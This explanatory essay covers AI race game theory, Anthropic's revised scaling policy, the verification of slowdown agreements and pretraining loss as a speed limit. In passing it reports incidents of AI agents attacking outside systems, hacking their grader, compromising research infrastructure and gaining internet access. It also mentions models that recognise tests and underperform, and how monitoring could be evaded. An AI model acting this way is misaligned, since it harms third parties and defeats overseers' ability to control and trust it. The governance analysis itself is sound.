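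Early aircraft went through a similar stage, and engineers learned from the crashes. This stage is more dangerous for AI if failures stay hidden until people depend on the system, or if nobody can recover from the first serious failure.

### A model of the race

Even a developer with no competitors would face this temptation, but competition makes it stronger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

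A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but this costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

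s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, or s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 2 and e = 1, teams are completely safe when there are two of them, but when there are five, they choose s = 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but it must keep its precautions light enough that the runner-up doesn't try to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − e), so it won't try to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ ÷ e. A team with a big lead can therefore be careful, while one that is only 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) runs a 90% risk of disaster.

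This is why information can be dangerous in the model: teams that know the race is close cut the most corners. The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

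Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Their exact percentages mean little, since nobody knows how to measure μ for AI. In the model, each team also chooses its precautions only once and cannot react to what the others do. A disaster can be worse than losing to a rival by at most the value of winning, which is a strange limit if the disaster is human extinction.

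### What later models change

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competitors that can react to each other. Two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance brings some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too.

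If the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may never stop themselves, and disaster is then certain. Knowing whether a rival has stopped therefore usually makes this race safer, whereas knowing a rival's capability usually made the race in the 2013 model more dangerous. But faster detection can also backfire when the firms are only moderately sure that their rival is rational, because each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. Even faster detection removes that problem.

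A firm keeps developing as long as the next step would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance that the step causes a disaster. If another month of development would raise profits by 3%, the firm goes ahead at any risk below 3%, even if the disaster would kill everyone, because it counts only its own lost profits. A monopolist would make the same kind of calculation and stop at the same point or sooner. Good information can slow the race without correcting the externality, because firms still ignore the harm to everyone else.

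Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which followed calls by several AI company heads to slow down, models firms that can pause while safety research catches up and then start again. If getting ahead of safety research carries a low risk of disaster, the firms always race. If the risk is high enough, racing can't last. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race. Secret AI models make restraint harder, because a firm that conceals its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

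*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. The model allows losing control of superintelligence to be far worse than losing the race. Both states pause out of self-interest if they consider the catastrophe bad enough, but they race if they fear it less, especially when they are evenly matched. In other cases, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up.

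Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are moving towards a pause, because open letters and opinion polls show growing fear of AI. This is the weaker part of their case, since a government can know what its voters fear and still race. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their model supports a more modest conclusion, that racing isn't always in a state's interest.

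### Two countries and two stable outcomes

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show how much a country's decision to rush to build superintelligence depends on what it expects the other side to do. Two countries, A and B, can each rush or go slowly. A thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if only A rushes, 60% if only B rushes and 10% if neither does.

Working out A's best choice takes a few more numbers, and the ones used here are purely illustrative. Let the risk be 55% if both countries rush. Let A value extinction at 0, a world order led by A at 1, one led by B at 0.3 and a shared one at 0.65. If both rush, each is equally likely to win, so surviving is worth 0.65 on average. A's expected payoffs are then:

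| | B goes slowly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 0.9 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| **A rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.45 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29 |

Suppose that B sees the mirror image of this table. Each country then thinks it would be the safer one to win. They can't both be right, but their choices depend on what they believe. A does better by matching B, whether B goes slowly or rushes, and the same is true for B. So both "slow, slow" and "rush, rush" are stable, although both countries think that rushing together is only half as good as going slowly together.

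Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. With these numbers, A should go slowly only if it is at least 67% sure that B will. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly points out that the case for racing assumes that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

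The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the countries value sharing power less. When a shared order is worth less than about 0.56, going slowly together is worth less than 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.50, so A does better by rushing even if B goes slowly. Each country then rushes whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer that neither rushed (as long as a shared order is worth more than about 0.33). Reassurance would be enough in the stag hunt, but here something has to make rushing less attractive.

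The heads of two leading developers have described preferences that fit a stag hunt. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Their answers are only weak evidence of what they would do, because a firm that planned to race would also want its rivals to believe it preferred to stop.

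Carlsmith also considers a case where B doesn't believe in the danger and thinks the risk of extinction is 1% whatever anyone does. If A goes slowly, B expects a payoff of 0.99 from rushing and 0.64 from going slowly. If A rushes, B expects 0.64 from rushing and 0.30 from going slowly. B therefore rushes in either case, and it sees no benefit in an agreement, since it expects 0.64 whether both countries rush or neither does. A then does better by rushing as well, even though it thinks the risk of extinction is then 55%. B would still rush if A were more trustworthy, but good evidence of the danger might change its mind.

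The evidence would have to show a large risk. A country with these values would rush alone at any risk below 35%, even if going slowly removed all the danger, because it values its own world order at 1 and a shared one at only 0.65. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. If A were less hostile, valuing B's order at 0.9 and a shared one at 0.95, it would rush alone only at risks below 5%.

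More countries or companies in the race make restraint harder. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, explains that in many standard models the temptation to defect grows with the number of players, because each bears a smaller share of the harm. That fits pollution better than extinction, which would kill every developer however many there were. With extinction, the number of developers matters mainly because one who rushes can undo the benefit of the others' restraint. Suppose A will go slowly only if it is at least 67% sure that all its rivals will too, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of doing so. With three rivals, the chance that all of them go slowly is 73%, which is enough for A. With four, it falls to 66%, which is not.

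### When everyone means well

An unsafe system might be released even if developers didn't compete. Suppose ten developers care only about the common good, but each has built an unsafe system and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases its system.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this as the unilateralist's curse. If N people can each take a harmful action, and each has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

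1 − (1 − p)^N

The most optimistic member of the group decides what happens, even though the group's average opinion may be sensible. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm and released a dozen or two. Their descendants became one of the country's worst pests.

Each of the ten developers would have to cut its own error rate from 5% to about 0.5% to bring the group's risk down from 40% to 5%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a related kind of caution. In one of their examples, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four people should go ahead only if it is at least one standard deviation above zero. A developer can apply this caution without talking to the others, by asking why none of them has released such a system and treating their restraint as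 a sign that its own tests may have missed something.

When rival AI developers hold back a system, it is hard to tell whether they think it is unsafe, because they may have commercial reasons or may not have finished it. A more cautious developer also falls behind, and the one with the lowest standards can still release its system. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system to be safe, the chance of at least one unsafe release would be about 40%. Relying on one outside test with the same error rate would lower that chance to 5%, but if the test failed, all ten might release unsafe systems.

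The curse is also open to misuse, since almost anyone who dislikes a new idea could invoke it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting without everyone's approval. The case for doing so is good when people can undo their mistakes, because many useful inventions began with someone whom most colleagues thought was wrong. It is much weaker for a release that nobody could reverse. Bostrom and colleagues themselves point out the opposite problem, in which one overly pessimistic member can block a good action that needs everyone's consent.

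### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known attempt by a developer to commit itself to resisting these pressures. From 2023 the company publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

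Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes an argument similar to the logic of "rush, rush". If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates the safeguards it will maintain regardless of what other developers do from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry.

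The claim about safety research is open to question. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, notes that a company that drops out of the race can continue its safety research and may even have more resources for it. However, it would no longer have the most advanced models to study. How much this matters depends on whether the hardest safety problems appear only in those models, as Hubinger expects.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that they were safe. But it couldn't show that they were dangerous either, and by the time a longer laboratory study ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous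 to persuade many of them. American politics had meanwhile turned against regulation, and some of the strongest security measures were more than any one company could manage.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gave his own reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought the old policy distorted the company's risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced years of delay. He also expected that if Anthropic paused alone on inconclusive evidence, people would see it as a false alarm. He did not rule out a future pause to warn of danger, but he didn't want to promise one.

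Karnofsky added that he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because he doubts the other developers would match a slowdown. In the two-country game, this is like facing a rival who rushes whatever the other country does. If he is right, a promise to pause alone would achieve little. But if some rivals would slow down when they saw others do so, his pessimism could help bring about the race he expects.

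Anthropic did keep two conditional promises to delay. First, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their safeguards before going ahead.

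Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy was also conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards but could weaken them if others didn't follow, whereas now it promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same. In a stag hunt, this change could decide the outcome. Two evenly matched developers with the old policy would both start out slowly and have no reason to speed up, but with the new one each could wait indefinitely for the other to slow down first.

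Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that reporting a high risk but releasing the model anyway would do the same. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. But they became more positive as they studied the policy, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

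Other critics were angrier. One, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a promise to pause is worth nothing if the company can change it at any time: "That's not how commitments work." Another said that people had based career choices on the policy. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected a policy of such a new kind to change a lot. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

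According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, told TIME he saw the change as a sign that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more concerned about the example the change set, and asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

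The remaining promises would be hard for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors' safety arguments are strong enough, and it says it will often lack the information to be sure.

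## How an agreement to slow down could be made and checked

Anthropic decides for itself when its remaining promises apply, so its rivals have little reason to rely on them. Before rivals can trust an agreement, someone other than the developer has to check that each party is keeping it. This is different from checking that an AI system is safe, though people often confuse the two. An inspector could establish that a developer had kept every term of an agreement without knowing whether its newest model was dangerous, just as a police officer with a speed gun can prove that a driver broke the limit without knowing whether the limit is right for that road.

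Checking a promise is usually the easier job, since an inspector can count computer chips. The parties also choose what counts as a breach, so they can pick something easy to observe, but it may have little to do with the danger.

### What the parties could limit

An agreement could set limits on chips, which developers need to train a model; on training, which gives the model its capabilities; or on running the model, which is when most of the harm occurs.

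| Limit on | What inspectors would check | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records, the number of chips in each data centre | Smuggle chips or build a secret data centre |
| Computing power for training | Logs from a sample of chips | Disguise training as ordinary customer use, or split it between sites |
| Capability | Scores on agreed tests | Make the model score badly, or never submit it |
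| Deployment | Public products, and records of which models staff use | Use an undeclared model inside the company |

Limits on chips are the easiest to check, because only a few companies can make the best chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide when it uses as much electricity as a town. These limits are also the crudest, because hospitals and chatbots use the same chips. Limits on deployment apply closest to the point where harm occurs, but a rule about public release would not cover a company that used an unreleased model to build its next one.

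In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each method independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would have a 98% chance. If a state found one trick that defeated all three technical methods, the chance would fall to 88%. Much of the technology did not exist when they wrote, and engineers had not tested the rest against a determined cheat.

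### Catching a secret training run

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* sets out how inspectors could check whether developers comply with a limit on training (Chinchilla was a language model). His scheme has three steps.

1. From time to time, software built into each chip stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if any weight changes, but nobody can work back from it to the weights.
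2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the owner which run each came from. They then repeat short stretches of that run to check that the record really produces those weights.

An owner who has trained a forbidden model must either show the inspectors the record of that run or fail to explain the fingerprints.

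Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run that lasts a month. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of missing every chip used for the run. The rule of three applies again, but here it helps the inspectors, because a forbidden run takes many chips. Using 100 chips for ten months instead doesn't help the country much. Each monthly inspection has only a 26% chance of finding one of those chips, but the chance of finding at least one over all ten inspections is still about 95%.

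The calculation covers only declared chips, so Shavit's scheme also needs somebody to track chips from the factory onwards. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a treaty based on such tracking in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility.

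The two limits work together. An H100 does very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A thousand would need about a month. Anyone cheating would therefore have to hide about a thousand chips. That is harder than hiding 16 but still quite possible, since a thousand would fit in a warehouse and draw a little over a megawatt. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be enough.

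The treaty's ceiling is very low by the standards of 2026. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. Scher and colleagues would set the ceiling at 10^24, a hundredth of that figure. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, whereas most proposals that companies discussed in 2026 would only slow it.

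### Research that needs few chips

A fixed limit on training weakens as researchers find better methods. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a capability that took 8 × 10^25 operations when the parties signed. Scher and colleagues therefore propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

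That part of the treaty would be the hardest to check. A training run fills a building for weeks, but an algorithm fits on a page, and a researcher can often test it on a model too small to come under any limit. Much of the work also has innocent uses, and a method that makes customer-service software cheaper to train may do the same for a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues propose legal bans backed by several kinds of verification, which have to rely heavily on people because there may be no unusual chip use to detect.

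An insider may eventually reveal that a country is breaking an agreement, but perhaps only after years, as happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspection regime, and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments had suspicions, but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989, more than a decade after it began.

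AI may make secret research easier to detect, because AI agents that do research need chips to run. At OpenAI, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A programme that depended on thousands of agents would need too much hardware to fit in a home. But agents doing research use chips in much the same way as agents working for customers, so inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on, which is among the secrets companies guard most closely.

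### From the July statement to the Paris Call

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that people could not understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signers included Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

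The employees asked only for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, so people who disagreed about the timing could all support the request. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, which is useful in a stag hunt. Another signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

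Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of "safety bars", minimum standards for continuing development that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

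In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored them. The economic damage was minimal, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

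Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. He thought they now had plenty to study, and believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Hubinger's view that the hardest problems appear only in more advanced models supports this argument, but it also suggests that a slowdown could come too early to be of much use.

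He proposed three steps:

- Companies give embedded outside evaluators continuing access, so that somebody can verify their promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Rival labs said within hours that they agreed with the general idea, but agreement alone was not enough for the remaining steps. Antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He also expected verification to be a serious problem in any deal with authoritarian states.

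On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

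OpenAI had by then begun to slow some of its own work, though in response to accidents rather than agreements. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, and reinforcement learning on its newest models stopped for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

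An agreement that limited only one class of model might barely reduce the total computing power companies use, because each company could move its chips to work the agreement didn't cover. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August, when it moved its Astra models into more secure computing environments after finding early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI data reported by The Next Web, the computing power going to those models fell by 59.2% in a week, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI wasn't trying to reduce its total use of chips, so this doesn't mean that its restriction failed.

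In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A declaration like this can build habits of cooperation, but a developer deciding whether to slow down would learn almost nothing from it about its most important rivals.

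The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary steps to law. He proposed legislation based on five principles:

1. Risk assessment requirements.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people in control.
5. Pacing the frontier of AI.

The first three would help people find out what a company is doing and how dangerous its models are. Only the last two would slow anyone down, and both need a way to measure speed.

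### Using pretraining loss as a speed limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure on 22 November. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

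loss = the average of −ln p over all the tokens

A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 every time has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 1/10 has a loss of 2.30. A loss of 0 would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible for ordinary text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss and is easier to interpret. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

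GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

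He suggested that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. For example, developers might stop at 0.70 until their monitors had caught nearly all the sabotage that testers planted. Lower loss is also connected to weaker monitoring. Pachocki had written in September that better pretraining makes models smarter without written reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

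The limits would matter soon, because OpenAI's loss is now falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate.

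The size of this acceleration is in some doubt. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample from its own code, and acknowledges that the sample is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this.

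Changing how text is split into tokens can alter the average loss of an equally good model. Suppose a model's average loss on a 100-token passage is 0.90, for a total of 90. If a new method splits the passage into 90 tokens and the model predicts it exactly as well as before, the total is still 90 but the average is now 1.00. Developers could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. They would also have to use the same test text, one that none of them had trained on.

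### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution", but said that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His first point was that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which now produces much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. To show this, he compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) gives the figures in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

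| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's next objection was that developers could cheat with almost no sacrifice. According to 凤凰网, they could change how they train a model so that its loss looked worse but its abilities did not suffer. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gave every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite, because −ln p has no upper limit as p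 approaches zero.

An auditor would spot that at once, but a smaller distortion would be enough. Suppose a developer has a model whose average loss is 0.76, and makes it give the correct token a probability of one in a million in one case out of a hundred. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, so the average rises to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. The model could still predict the other 99% of tokens as well as before. Larsen and colleagues conclude that auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. It might also be unclear what counted as cheating, since a developer could have honest reasons to try a new training method.

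Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The o3 experiments, in which later versions sided more with the grader, give this concern some support. Something similar to what Kaplan described happened at OpenAI in August, when limits on one class of model left more computing power for others.

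In addition to loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to make. METR could only roughly estimate the effect on research speed, even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A finished model may also recognise a test and underperform. A developer can distort a raw model's loss, but the model has not yet had the reinforcement learning that might give it a reason to distort the result itself.

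Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki had already acknowledged: comparing different labs is hard, loss doesn't correspond to particular dangers, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The unknown minimum makes it hard to choose a limit, because a fall of 0.05 might mean much more when little room for improvement remains.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that a limit that misses part of the problem is incomplete rather than harmful, and that developers could add further limits later. Their argument depends on developers adding those limits, and developers might instead treat one agreed number as enough. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that monitoring and the share of AI development done by AI deserve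 at least as much attention.

### Progress that piles up during a slowdown

Larsen and colleagues are more worried about an overhang, which is progress that researchers have made but no one is allowed to use yet. If pretraining stops at a limit while research on algorithms continues, developers will know how to build a much stronger model than any they have. A thief could then use that knowledge, or one company could break the agreement and jump ahead. When the limit ends, all the developers might rush to build such a model.

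Nearly every way of slowing down creates some overhang. Companies that move chips from capability research to safety can later move them back, and companies that delay a model's release already have the model. Larsen and colleagues think the extra time is usually still worth having, unless the rush at the end does more harm than the delay did good. They would reduce the overhang by also limiting research on pretraining algorithms, but this research is hard to check because it needs few chips.

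Amodei has suggested a different kind of limit, in which a company waits for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. If building the first model takes four months and each new model halves the time needed for the next, ten models would take just under 8 months. If all work on the next model stopped for two months after each one, the ten would take about 26 months. In practice, older models could keep working during the wait, so the delay would be shorter. A company could cheat by letting its researchers use the new model during the wait. Outsiders could not see this happening, but embedded evaluators might.

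### Objections to slowing down

The political scientist Dave Karpf has criticised the idea that the AI industry can police itself, and events in 2026 lend support to that criticism. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the same executives would run the first layer of controls. The other layers might catch what they missed, but a company that ignored its own auditor would break only a moral promise.

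Self-policing may prepare the way for law. Companies are already learning to work with embedded evaluators, and a regulator could later make the arrangement compulsory. Pachocki and Amodei both want legal requirements. But executives who call for regulation give up nothing until it arrives, which may never happen, and they can cite its absence as a reason not to slow down.

Another objection is that an agreement to slow down could concentrate power. If today's leading companies decide how fast AI may advance, they have an interest in rules that preserve their lead, and a small newcomer would find it harder to pay for auditors and safety cases. Amodei says that pacing would let companies do vital work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An international body that could inspect every large data centre and shut down forbidden training would have great power over everybody who depends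 on AI. Baker and colleagues say verification needs safeguards against abuse of such power. Fingerprints that reveal nothing about a model would help by giving inspectors less information to misuse.

A fast race may also concentrate power. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a company that is two months ahead might soon be impossible to catch. A slower pace would give its competitors and governments time to respond. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a strong reason to put a public authority in charge of limits and apply them equally, but a weaker reason to have no limits.

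Many opponents of a slowdown worry most about losing ground to rivals, especially China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and drops to half speed while China keeps its pace. The lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone after a year. This estimate overstates the loss if the follower depends on copying the leader, but understates it if the follower can use stolen algorithms. It also assumes that China would not slow down, which is what an agreement is meant to change.

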